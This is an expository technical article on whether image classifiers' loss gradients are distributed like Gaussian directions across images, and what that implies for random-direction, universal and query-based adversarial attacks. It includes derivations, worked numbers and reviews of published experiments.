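# Are the loss gradients of image classifiers Gaussian across images, and what does that mean for random-direction attacks?

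## The question and its terms

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck". A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so the classifier receives an image of height H and width W as a vector of 3HW numbers. That count is the input dimension, d, which is 3,072 for 32×32 colour images and 150,528 for 224×224 ones.

Most classifiers compute a score for every label and output the label with the highest score. During training, a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead leave the weights alone and change the image to raise the loss. The US standards institute NIST (2025) credits two groups with independently finding an effective way to do this in 2013 by following gradients.

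The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value, at fixed weights. It points in the direction in which small changes to the image worsen the prediction fastest. The question is whether the gradients for thousands of images, each rescaled to length one, are spread over the sphere like draws from a Gaussian distribution that favours no direction. If they are, an attacker who cannot see the gradient and wants one perturbation for many images has no reason to prefer one guess over another. If the gradients favour some directions, some guesses are better than others. The distribution of gradients makes no difference when the attacker perturbs a single image in a direction chosen uniformly at random.

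### A classifier with three pixels

Take an image with three grey pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier that chooses between the labels +1 and −1. Let it be logistic regression, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described as perhaps the simplest model one can consider here. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs +1 if the total is positive. With weights w = (2, −1, 2) and constant −1.5, the image x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) gets the score

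1.2 − 0.4 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.3,

so the label is +1. Suppose that this is correct.

The loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), about 0.554. Its derivatives with respect to the three pixels are −0.426 times the weights, where 0.426 is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The input gradient is therefore (−0.851, 0.426, −0.851), and its length is 1.277. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the gradient direction, (−2/3, 1/3, −2/3). A step in this direction darkens the outer pixels and lightens the middle one half as much.

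Among small steps of a given length, one along the gradient raises the loss the most. For a small perturbation δ and gradient g, the loss rises by about g·δ, which equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The image fixes the length of g and the attacker's budget fixes the length of δ, so the attacker can change only the cosine, which is called the alignment of the perturbation. It reaches its maximum of 1 when δ points along g. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the contributions of separate pixels add up in an adversarial perturbation but tend to cancel in a random one.

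The boundary distance of an image is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. Here the score falls by 3 (the length of w) per unit of movement along the gradient, so the boundary distance is 0.3/3 = 0.1. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives the distance to a flat boundary along any direction as the boundary distance divided by the alignment. An attacker who darkens only the first pixel has an alignment of 2/3, so the distance is 0.1/(2/3) = 0.15. A budget of 0.12 is therefore enough to change the label by moving along the gradient, but not by darkening only the first pixel.

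The argument holds only for small steps, because the gradient changes with the image. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, the linear estimate is off by at most K/2 times the squared length of the perturbation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took their experiments as strong evidence that the linear term dominates in practice.

The "strongest" step also depends on how its size is measured. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the best step uses only the signs of the gradient. This is the "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues. In the example, changing every pixel by 0.06 in the pattern (−, +, −) brings the score to zero. This change has a Euclidean length of 0.104, slightly more than the minimum. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes a version that divides the gradient by its Euclidean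 length, "Fast Gradient L2". Euclidean length is the natural measure for studying directions because rotations don't change it.

Without rescaling to length one, a few images with large gradients would dominate any average, because raw gradients vary widely in length. In AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks*, the lengths for a handful of 3,072-value images range from 0.000002 to 0.003.

### What an attacker can see

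A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights, and can compute the gradient. Other attackers can only send images to the model and read its output. NIST divides them into score-based attackers, who receive the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attackers, who receive only the final label. A query is one evaluation of the model on an image the attacker chooses, and attackers usually try to keep the number of queries low.

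An attacker who sees the model's scores can calculate the loss at any image they send, but not its derivatives. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes two ways to use these losses. One is to estimate the gradient by comparing the loss at an image with the loss at slightly altered copies. The other is random search, which repeatedly proposes a random perturbation, queries the model, and keeps the perturbation if it helped. An attacker who sees only labels can also search. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which moves along the border between correctly and wrongly classified images by proposing random steps and rejecting the bad ones.

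The crudest method is a random-direction attack, which adds a perturbation of fixed length in a random direction and uses no feedback. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that changes the labels of many images, and its fooling rate is the share of images whose label it changes.

### Unit vectors are almost Gaussian

A vector of length one cannot be exactly Gaussian. None of its coordinates can exceed 1, whereas a Gaussian variable has some chance of exceeding any number. Its squared coordinates must also add up to 1, so they cannot be independent, because when one is large the others have to be small.

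The uniform distribution on the sphere is the closest equivalent of a Gaussian for unit vectors. It is isotropic, meaning that it stays the same after any rotation. (Many probability textbooks use "isotropic" for a weaker condition, that the variance is the same in every direction.) One can sample from it in d dimensions by drawing d independent standard Gaussian numbers and dividing the resulting vector by its length. By symmetry, each coordinate has mean zero and its square averages 1/d, so its variance is 1/d. The typical size of a coordinate is 0.018 when d is 3,072 and 0.0026 when d is 150,528.

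In high dimension, dividing by the length changes the scale but leaves the bell shape nearly intact, because the length is nearly constant. The squared length of the Gaussian vector has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so the length varies by only about 1.3% at 3,072 dimensions and 0.2% at 150,528. Probabilists often call this near-Gaussian behavior Poincaré's observation, though *Entropy and a generalisation of `Poincare's Observation'* traces it back to Mehler.

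Diaconis and Freedman (1987), in *A dozen de Finetti-style results in search of a theory*, gave an explicit bound on how far the coordinates of a uniform unit vector are from Gaussian, and Dümbgen, Samworth and Wellner (2019), in *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios*, improved it by a factor of more than two. The bound is on total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. For k coordinates of a uniform unit vector in d dimensions, multiplied by √d, the distance to a standard Gaussian is below δ/(2 − δ), where δ = (k + 2)/d. At d = 3,072, the bound is 0.0005 for one coordinate, 0.017 for a hundred together and 0.19 for a thousand. For the whole vector the distance is 1, the maximum, because a Gaussian vector has zero probability of landing exactly on the sphere. So a claim that directions are Gaussian can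 only apply to a limited number of coordinates or projections taken together.

Samani (2025) proved a companion result about a single vector in *An Exponential Concentration Inequality for the Components of a Uniform Random Vector*: a histogram of all the coordinates of one uniform random unit vector is very likely to be close to a bell curve. By his bound, there is at most a 1% chance that the cumulative histogram differs from the Gaussian one by more than 0.09 when d is 3,072, or by more than 0.013 when d is 150,528. Because one vector is enough to produce a bell curve, it is hard to treat a bell curve as evidence about many images.

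### Four meanings of "the gradients are Gaussian"

People can mean at least four things by the phrase, and each asks for more than the one before.

(a) Bell-shaped coordinates: a histogram of the numbers inside the gradients follows a bell curve.

(b) "Gaussian directions" means that, across images, the gradient directions are distributed like Gaussian vectors with mean zero and some covariance, each rescaled to length one. The variance may be larger in some directions than in others.

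(c) Isotropic directions: the covariance is the same in every direction, so the gradient directions look uniform on the sphere.

(d) Independence: the directions are isotropic, and they are also unrelated to the boundary distance and to what the image shows.

Bell-shaped coordinates are very weak evidence for the rest. In logistic regression, the gradient is always a multiple of the weight vector w, so every image has the same gradient direction up to sign. If the weights happen to have a bell-shaped histogram, pooling the gradient coordinates of a million images gives a bell curve, even though all the gradients lie on one line. A shared direction can make a model very easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Adding one fixed pattern of signs to images of one digit and subtracting it from images of the other, at a strength of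 0.25 per pixel, raised the error from 1.6% to 99%.

Even together, (a) and (b) do not imply (c), as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose that across images each of the two derivatives is a standard Gaussian variable, that the pair is jointly Gaussian, and that their correlation is 0.9. A histogram of the raw derivatives is an exact bell curve, identical to the one that uncorrelated derivatives would give. But the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both pixels brighten together, and 0.1 along the diagonal where one brightens as the other darkens. Such a correlation is plausible because neighbouring pixels in real images tend to vary together.

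The second-moment matrix captures this lopsidedness. It is the average, over images, of the gradient direction times its transpose. Its trace is 1, and for isotropic directions it equals the identity divided by d. For any fixed unit perturbation v, the matrix gives the mean squared alignment of v with the gradient directions. In the two-pixel example, with the gradients rescaled to length one, the mean squared alignment is 0.81 along the diagonal and 0.19 perpendicular to it, compared with 0.5 in both directions for isotropic gradients.

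The effective dimension summarises the matrix in a single number. It is one divided by the average squared cosine between the gradient directions of two independently drawn images. It equals d when the directions are isotropic. For the correlated pair it is about 1.4 instead of 2, and for logistic regression it is 1, however many pixels the images have. Directions can have an effective dimension of d and still be far from uniform on the sphere, for example if they point only along the pixel axes, equally often along each.

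Independence can fail even when isotropy holds. Suppose the gradient directions of two-pixel images are uniform on the circle, but images with nearly horizontal gradients are close to the decision boundary and all others are far from it. A short horizontal perturbation will then change many more labels than a vertical one of the same length.

The phrase "unrelated to what the image shows" is useful as a claim about prediction, meaning that knowing an image's class, or where its edges are, would not help an attacker guess the gradient's direction. This phrase also cannot be taken quite literally, because once the weights are fixed, the image completely determines its gradient wherever the gradient exists. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) notes that the networks it studies are differentiable at almost every input.

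### Three sources of randomness

A statement that some gradient or alignment "is Gaussian" needs a source of randomness, and there are three candidates.

The image may be random while the network stays fixed. The four meanings above describe this case, and a measurement on a trained classifier addresses it.

The weights may be random while the image stays fixed. Theorists often work this way because a network's weights are random before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, draws the weights of the final layer from a Gaussian distribution. Such a theorem might show that the gradient at one image is Gaussian over many possible networks. This would not imply that the gradients of many images in one network are spread out, since all those images pass through the same weights.

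Alternatively, the attacker's direction may be random while the network and the image stay fixed. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses this setting in its proofs, where rotational symmetry alone determines the distribution of the dot product between a fixed gradient and a Gaussian perturbation. The symmetry comes from how the attacker samples the perturbation, so the gradient can be any vector, even the same one for every image.

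### Which attacks depend on which claim

A white-box attacker has the gradient, so a white-box attack does not depend on any of the four claims. A random-direction attack that draws a fresh isotropic direction for each image does not depend on them either, because the direction's alignment with the gradient has the same distribution whichever way the gradient points. Whether a given alignment is enough to change the label depends on the distance to the boundary and the boundary's shape.

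But when an attacker reuses one direction on many images, its mean squared alignment with the gradients depends on their second-moment matrix, so some directions are better than others on average unless isotropy (c) holds. The fooling rate also depends on whether the well-aligned images are the ones near the boundary, so independence (d) matters too. Designers of universal perturbations optimise the perturbation on a sample of images instead of choosing it at random.

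Whether random search relies on how gradients vary across images depends on where its proposals come from. Isotropic proposals drawn afresh do not rely on this variation. An attacker who draws proposals from a narrower family assumes that gradients favour that family, and so are not isotropic. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) made two such assumptions when they biased the Boundary Attack's random steps towards certain image frequencies and towards the gradients of a surrogate, a different model to which the attacker has full access. The frequency bias requires only an uneven distribution of gradients that many images share. The surrogate bias changes with each image, so it requires the gradient's direction to be predictable from the image, contrary to (d).

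No attack depends on bell-shaped coordinates (a) as such. Gaussian directions (b) matter mainly to an attacker who studies past gradients. If the claim holds, the covariance contains everything the attacker can learn from those gradients about the directions of new ones. If it fails, there may be clusters or other patterns that the attacker could also exploit.

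## How closely a random direction aligns with a gradient

An attacker who cannot see an image's gradient can still draw a direction uniformly from the sphere. The alignment of that direction with the gradient is a random number between −1 and 1 whose distribution depends only on the input dimension d.

### The distribution of the alignment

The gradient direction g and the attacker's direction u both have length one, so their alignment is the dot product g·u. Because u is isotropic, rotating the coordinate axes so that the first one points along g does not change the distribution of u. In the new axes, the alignment is the first coordinate of u. Like any coordinate of a uniformly random unit vector, it has mean zero and variance exactly 1/d.

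We can find the whole distribution by slicing the sphere at right angles to g. The points with alignment t form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − t²), whose size is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−2)/2). Because the original sphere's surface curves, a slice of thickness dt cuts out a band of width dt/√(1 − t²). Multiplying the size by the width gives a density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the same density with its constant, Γ(d/2)/(√π Γ((d−1)/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

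With three pixels the exponent is zero, so every alignment is equally likely. A random direction then has a 45% chance of an alignment above 0.1 with the gradient and a 5% chance of one above 0.9. With 3,072 pixel values the exponent is 1,534.5, and the density at 0.1 is about one five-millionth of the density at zero.

The squared alignment has the Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2. We can draw u by dividing a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers by its length. The squared alignment is then X/(X + Y), where X is the square of the first number and Y is the sum of the squares of the others. X and Y are independent chi-squared variables with 1 and d − 1 degrees of freedom, so the ratio has this Beta distribution. *Noise is All You Need* (2025) states this result for Gaussian noise and any fixed direction. The mean is 1/d, which agrees with the variance above.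 Because this average is small, attackers who estimate gradients from queries need many queries. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent*, Ye (2026) proved a guarantee for smooth, strongly convex functions in which the number of queries grows in proportion to d.

For large d and small t, the density is close to a bell curve with variance 1/d, proportional to exp(−dt²/2). *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) credits Borel with first noting an equivalent result, that the angle between two random directions, measured from a right angle and multiplied by √d, tends to a standard Gaussian. By the bound of Dümbgen and colleagues, approximating the alignment by a Gaussian with variance 1/d changes any probability by less than 0.0005 at d = 3,072. About 99.7% of random directions have an alignment within 0.054 of zero at that size,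 and within 0.0077 at d = 150,528. The angle varies around 90 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.03 degrees for the smaller images and 0.15 degrees for the larger ones.

The average absolute alignment in d dimensions is about √(2/(πd)). *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) derives the exact value, Γ(d/2)/(√π Γ((d+1)/2)), from the fact that a Gaussian vector's length is independent of its direction. The vector's component along the gradient equals its length times the alignment, so the average absolute component, √(2/π), equals the average length times the average absolute alignment. Dividing by the average length, which is close to √d, gives the approximation. The average absolute alignment is 0.0144 at 3,072 dimensions and 0.0021 at 150,528.

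### Why every gradient gives the same distribution

Nothing in this derivation used any property of g except its length. The reason is a symmetry that holds for all gradients at once.

For any two unit vectors g and g′, some rotation R carries g to g′. Rotating two vectors together does not change their dot product, so g′·u equals g·(R⁻¹u), where R⁻¹ is the reverse rotation. Since u is isotropic, R⁻¹u has the same distribution as u, so g′·u has the same distribution as g·u.

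Now suppose the image is also random, and the attacker draws u independently of it. For any given image, the gradient is a fixed vector, so the alignment has the distribution derived above. Because this distribution is the same for every image, averaging over images doesn't change it, and the alignment is independent of the image, including its class and its distance from the boundary. This holds whether the gradients all lie on one line, as in logistic regression, form clusters, or spread evenly over the sphere. The argument requires only that the gradient is nonzero and that u is isotropic and independent of the image.

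*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses the symmetry to estimate the length of a gradient the attacker can't see. The attacker takes a small step along each of several random directions and divides each change in loss by the step size, which gives approximately the gradient's length times its alignment with that direction. The average square of these values is about the squared length divided by d, so multiplying it by d gives an estimate of the squared length. With 200 directions, this estimate is typically off by about 10%, whichever way the gradient points.

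If gradient directions are isotropic across images, the alignment has the same distribution when the perturbation direction v is fixed and the image is drawn at random. In coordinates whose first axis points along v, the alignment is the first coordinate of a uniformly random gradient direction. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) explains that the angle between two random points in a ball likewise has the same distribution whether both are drawn at random or the direction of the first is treated as fixed.

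The formula is the same, but whether it holds now depends on a property of the classifier instead of on how the attacker samples. Drawing a new random direction for each of 10,000 images and plotting the alignments will produce a bell curve even for logistic regression, so the plot gives no information about how the gradients are distributed.

Suppose an attacker draws a single isotropic direction and adds it to 10,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each. For each image, the chance that the direction's alignment with the loss gradient exceeds 0.05 is 0.28%, so on average 28 images exceed that level, whatever the classifier. The classifier does affect how much the count varies from draw to draw. If the gradient directions are independent and isotropic, almost every draw gives between 12 and 44 images. In logistic regression with two equally common labels, half the gradients point one way along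 a line and half point the other way, so a draw has a 0.56% chance of giving 5,000 images and otherwise gives none. An attacker who can look at some gradients before choosing a direction gains a large advantage in logistic regression and very little when the gradients are isotropic.

### The best of many draws

Large alignments are rare, and a bound on how rare they are follows from the moments of the distribution. The average of the alignment raised to the power 2k is

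1·3·5···(2k − 1) / [d(d + 2)···(d + 2k − 2)],

which is never larger than the same average for a Gaussian with variance 1/d. It follows that the average of e^(λ × alignment) is at most e^(λ²/(2d)) for every λ. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive variable can be far above its mean, then bounds the chance of an alignment of at least t by e^(−λt + λ²/(2d)). The choice λ = dt makes this smallest and gives

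P(alignment ≥ t) ≤ exp(−dt²/2).

The same averages limit the best of N independent draws. The exponential of λ times the best alignment is at most the sum of the exponentials for all N draws, whose average is at most N·e^(λ²/(2d)). Taking logarithms shows that the expected best alignment is at most (ln N)/λ + λ/(2d), and the best choice of λ turns this into

√(2 ln N / d).

This is an upper limit, but also a good approximation when N is large and ln N is much smaller than d. Cai and colleagues proved a related result, that the largest squared cosine among all pairs of n random directions is about (4 ln n − ln ln n)/d. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the leading term is again twice the logarithm of the number of cosines, divided by d.

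The formula's results are somewhat too high at practical values of N, as the table shows. The table's expected values come from the Gaussian approximation with a small correction for the sphere, and the numbers of draws in the last row come from the exact distribution.

| | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical alignment, 1/√d | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Best of 1,000 draws, by the formula | 0.067 | 0.0096 |
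| Best of 1,000 draws, expected value | 0.058 | 0.0084 |
| Best of 1,000,000 draws, by the formula | 0.095 | 0.0135 |
| Best of 1,000,000 draws, expected value | 0.088 | 0.0125 |
| Average number of draws to reach 0.1 | 72 million | about 3×10^330 |

We can also describe the best of N draws by the level of alignment that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N. *On the Optimality of Random Partial Sphere Coverings in High Dimensions* (2025) uses this level to define a cap, the part of the sphere around a given point that contains a fraction 1/N of the surface. For a million draws at d = 3,072, the level is 0.086. The best of the million lands inside the cap about 63% of the time, since all of them miss with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%.

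Because N enters only through the square root of its logarithm, extra draws help very little. Doubling the best alignment takes the fourth power of the number of draws, so an attacker who has made a thousand would need a trillion. The attacker also has to know which draw was best, and finding out takes queries. (Combining the model's answers to many queries into an estimate of the gradient is far more efficient than keeping the single best draw.)

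Dimension matters even more when the target alignment is fixed. An alignment of 0.1 is 5.5 standard deviations from zero in 3,072 dimensions and 38.8 in 150,528 dimensions, where no feasible amount of computing would find it by random sampling.

The Gaussian approximation needs care at such distances because its error is only guaranteed to be within 0.0005, which is tiny for everyday probabilities but far larger than a probability of one in 72 million. *The Price of Almost Navigability* (2026) compares the two tails and finds a correction of order exp(a⁴/d), where a is the number of standard deviations. Expanding the exact density shows that the sphere's tail is smaller than the Gaussian one by a factor of roughly exp(a⁴/(4d)). For an alignment of 0.1 at d = 3,072, the difference is only about 8%, with 67 million draws needed by the Gaussian tail and 72 million by the exact law. For the same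 alignment at d = 150,528, the Gaussian tail is too large by a factor of about 44.

### Random sign vectors

When the attacker can change each pixel value only up to a fixed limit, the natural perturbations are sign vectors, which raise or lower every value by the same amount. Scaled to length one, a sign vector has coordinates of ±1/√d. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* has a theorem on how many random sign vectors an attacker must draw to get one that aligns well with the gradient.

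Let ζ be the alignment the attacker wants and δ the chance of failure they accept. The theorem states that, for some constant C of at least 1, drawing

m ≥ ln(1/δ) · exp(C·d·ζ²)

sign vectors independently and uniformly is enough to have at least one reach ζ with probability 1 − δ. As an example, the authors take images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32×32 colour images, with C = 1, a target of 0.1 and a 50% chance of success. The paper prints the answer as "1.5^13", which would be only about 195 draws. The formula shows that this is a misprint: d·ζ² is 30.72, and ln 2 times e^30.72 is about 1.5×10^13, or 15 trillion.

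Under the Gaussian tail, the chance of reaching an alignment of 0.1 in one draw is 1.5×10⁻⁸, so about 46 million draws are enough for a 50% chance. The number in the theorem's example is more than 300,000 times higher. For isotropic directions, the exact law gives 50 million draws.

Most of the gap comes from a factor of one half that disappears in the last step of the proof. The proof begins with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for sums of independent bounded variables, which limits the chance that one sign vector reaches ζ to at most exp(−dζ²/2). It then writes the true chance p as exp(−C·d·ζ²/2), which defines C. The chance that all m draws fail is (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm), so

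m = ln(1/δ) · exp(C·d·ζ²/2)

draws are enough. The final line of the proof has C·d·ζ² in the exponent instead of half of it. With C defined in this way, the printed condition still guarantees success whenever p is positive, because drawing more vectors than necessary does no harm. But dropping the half squares the exponential. In the example, e^15.36, which is 4.7 million, becomes e^30.72, which is 22 trillion.

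Setting C = 1 causes a smaller error in the opposite direction. With the half restored, the formula gives 3.2 million draws, which is too few. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on the chance of success, and C = 1 treats that limit as the chance itself. A Gaussian tail at *a* standard deviations is smaller than exp(−*a*²/2) by a factor of about *a*√(2π), which is 14 when *a* is 5.54. *Spherical Discrepancy Minimization and Algorithmic Lower Bounds for Covering the Sphere* (2019) uses a lower bound on the Gaussian tail that also falls as exp(−*a*²/2)/*a*, so a sharper proof could not remove the factor of *a*. Multiplying 3.2 million by *a*√(2π) raises the estimate to about 46 million, which corresponds to C ≈ 1.17.

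The accuracy of the Gaussian estimate for sign vectors depends on the gradient, because sign vectors are not isotropic. Their mean squared alignment with any gradient is 1/d, as for isotropic directions, but the rest of the distribution can differ. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* justifies its Gaussian model of search directions by noting that, under mild conditions, one-dimensional projections of many kinds of high-dimensional random vectors are close to Gaussian. This is reasonable for sign vectors if the gradient is spread over many pixel values.

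The theorem fails for sign vectors if the gradient is concentrated on a few pixel values. If only one pixel value affects the loss, every sign vector has an alignment of +0.018 or −0.018 at d = 3,072, and none reaches 0.1. The true chance p is then zero, so no finite C exists, and the theorem is false for this gradient even though it is stated for any unit vector. Sign vectors also cannot reach 0.1 when 30 or fewer of the 3,072 derivatives are nonzero, because their largest possible alignment with k nonzero derivatives is √(k/d). An isotropic direction still has its usual chance of about one in 72 million against any of these gradients.

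## From alignment to a changed label

Alignment with the gradient only helps an attacker if the perturbation is long enough to carry the image across the decision boundary.

### The success formula

Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat, that it lies at distance r, and that the gradient points straight at it. As in the three-pixel example, a perturbation with alignment c then reaches the boundary at a length of r/c, so one of length ε changes the label when

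εc ≥ r.

For an isotropic random direction, c√d is close to a standard Gaussian number. One draw therefore succeeds with probability about

Q(r√d/ε),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number exceeds z. With a flat boundary this probability stays below one half however long the noise is, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. It is 16% when ε = r√d, 2.3% at half that length and 0.003% at a quarter of it.

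An attacker who follows the gradient needs a perturbation of length only r. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation, or about 55 times longer for an image with 3,072 pixel values and 388 times longer for one with 150,528.

For a 32×32 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a boundary distance of 0.5, the smallest adversarial perturbation changes a typical pixel value by 0.009, which is hard to see. Random noise of the same length would need an alignment of exactly 1 to change the label, which has probability zero. Noise of length 5 needs an alignment of at least 0.1, which occurs in one draw in 72 million. Noise of length 27.7 changes the label 16% of the time, but it also changes a typical pixel value by 0.5, half the range from black to white.

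The 0.5 matches the boundary distance because noise with standard deviation s in each pixel value has a length of about s√d, so the formula becomes Q(r/s), which doesn't depend on the dimension. For a given r, then, high dimension doesn't protect an image against a given amount of noise per pixel. But it lets an attacker who knows the gradient spread a perturbation of length r over more pixels, so that each one changes less.

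### Why the least secure images dominate

If the attacker draws a new isotropic random direction for each image, the expected fooling rate is the average of Q(r√d/ε) over the images' boundary distances r, regardless of the images' gradient directions.

Because Q falls so steeply, almost all of this average comes from images very close to a boundary. Suppose that in a set of 32×32 images, 95% have a boundary distance of 0.5 and 5% have a distance of 0.05, and that the noise has length 2. Each close image then has an 8.3% chance of changing its label, and each of the others has a chance below 10⁻⁴³, so the fooling rate is 0.41%. Putting the average distance of 0.48 into the formula would give a rate of practically zero.

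Real distances vary continuously. If p is the density of images at distance zero from a boundary, the fooling rate for short noise of length ε is about 0.4·p·ε/√d. This rate is proportional to ε, although the chance that any single image's label changes rises far more abruptly. With exponentially distributed distances averaging 0.5, noise of length 2 changes just under 3% of labels, and about half of those changes occur in the 3.5% of images within 0.018 of a boundary.

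Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied an extreme case where two classes fill the two halves of a ball and the boundary is the flat cut between them. When the dimension d is high, nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to the cut, and the typical distance to it shrinks like 1/√d. They proved that the chance of a random perturbation changing a label stays above a positive constant as d grows. The Gaussian approximation puts this chance at about 25% when the perturbation is as long as the ball's radius. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, the chance falls exponentially with d.

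### Curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √d rule and worked out how flat a boundary has to be for it to hold. They bounded how far one must move from an image along a random line, in either direction, to change the label. For a flat boundary between two classes, this distance is between 0.31 and 33 times r√d with at least 90% probability. The exact distribution of the alignment narrows the range to between 0.51 and 16 times r√d, with a median of 1.5 times r√d. The mean distance is infinite because some lines run almost parallel to the boundary.

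Their theorem also covers an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The projection of the gradient direction onto the subspace has a squared length of about m/d, so the best alignment is about √(m/d) and the required length is r√(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times longer than the smallest one.

Curvature matters more for random noise than for an adversarial perturbation because the noise has to travel much farther. Noise of length r√d moves the image about that far sideways. Over this distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from a flat one by about (r√d)²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than dr/2. In the example above, dr/2 is 768, whereas the longest diagonal of the space of valid images is 55.

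Fawzi and colleagues proved that a much stricter condition is sufficient. For a single random line, with each tail set at 5%, their condition requires R to be at least 5,400 times dr, or about 8 million in the example.

A curved boundary can help or hinder a random-direction attack, depending on which way it bends. If the boundary encloses the example image in a sphere of radius 10, noise in almost any direction crosses it after a length of about 3.1 instead of 27.7. If the boundary bends away from the image with the same radius, most random directions never reach it. The linear effect of random noise on the loss averages to zero, while the second-order effect averages to ε²/(2d) times the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, recall the related result that training with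 Gaussian noise amounts to penalising this trace.

Fawzi and colleagues tested their rule on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each. They measured the smallest perturbation in a random subspace that changed the label and divided it by the prediction, r√(d/m). The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every subspace size they tried, down to m = d/100. This is good evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat out to about ten times the boundary distance. A perturbation in a single random direction has to go 55 or 388 times the boundary distance, and the paper's only evidence at that range is one picture of a cauliflower that a network relabels as an artichoke. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries of three classifiers looked nearly flat except at "junction" points, where the boundaries with two different classes meet.

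### How fast the gradient changes

In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) measured local linearity more directly. They used two networks trained to resist attacks, a Swin-L for ImageNet and a WideResNet for CIFAR-100 (32×32 images in 100 classes). They moved each test image in 100 small steps, either in a random direction or along its gradient, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 in total for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-100. At each step they divided the length of the change in the gradient by the gradient's original length.

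Along random directions, this ratio was very small and varied little between images. Along the gradient, it was larger because small deviations added up. Its average was nearly the same for both datasets, although the ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many pixel values.

How much a random step changes the gradient depends on the typical curvature over all d directions. If a few directions are strongly curved and the rest are nearly flat, little of a random step lies along the curved ones, whereas much of a step along the gradient may. This makes the linear model more reliable for random noise than for a gradient attack of the same length.

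But random noise has to be much longer to succeed. A limit of 8/255 allows a change of 0.031 per pixel value, while the noise in the CIFAR-sized example changes a typical value by 0.5, about 16 times as much. The measurements therefore support the formula for weak noise, where its predicted success rate is tiny for most images. They don't show whether it holds for noise long enough to begin changing most labels. Ordinary networks may also be less linear than these robust ones.

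### Classifiers that withstand noise

Sutton and colleagues compared random noise with gradient attacks. They split three datasets (CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and German traffic signs) into two-class problems and trained a small convolutional network for each problem. They then moved every correctly classified image along its gradient direction, tried 256 lengths between 0 and 5, and recorded the shortest one that changed the label. To each image whose label changed, they added 2,000 random perturbations at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the recorded length. They counted an image as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 changed its label. They also tested two standard ImageNet networks on 20,480 images.

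The table shows results on images the networks had not trained on. For the three smaller datasets, the values are medians over problems that pair consecutive classes. The noise rows give the share of attackable images.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack succeeds | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
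| Noise 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Noise 5 times as long | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Noise 10 times as long | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The networks withstand noise well, especially in high dimension, as the √d rule predicts, but they are much more vulnerable than the formula predicts. At ten times the boundary distance, one draw on a CIFAR-10 image should succeed once in 72 million, so 2,000 draws should fool about 0.003% of images, but they fooled 40.6%. The paper's theorem limits the chance that one draw succeeds to at most ½(1 − r²/ε²)^(d/2), or about one in 10 million, which is also far too low to explain the result.

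One likely reason is that the recorded length is only an upper limit on the boundary distance. The attack searches along a single line, and the boundary may be closer in another direction. If the true distance is 61% of the recorded length, 2,000 draws at ten times that length have an even chance of at least one success. For the same chance on ImageNet, the true distance would have to be about 9% of the recorded length. The tested lengths are about 0.02 apart, which could matter here because it makes the recorded length much too large for images that almost touch a boundary. Noise would also be more likely to cross the boundary if the boundary curved towards the image.

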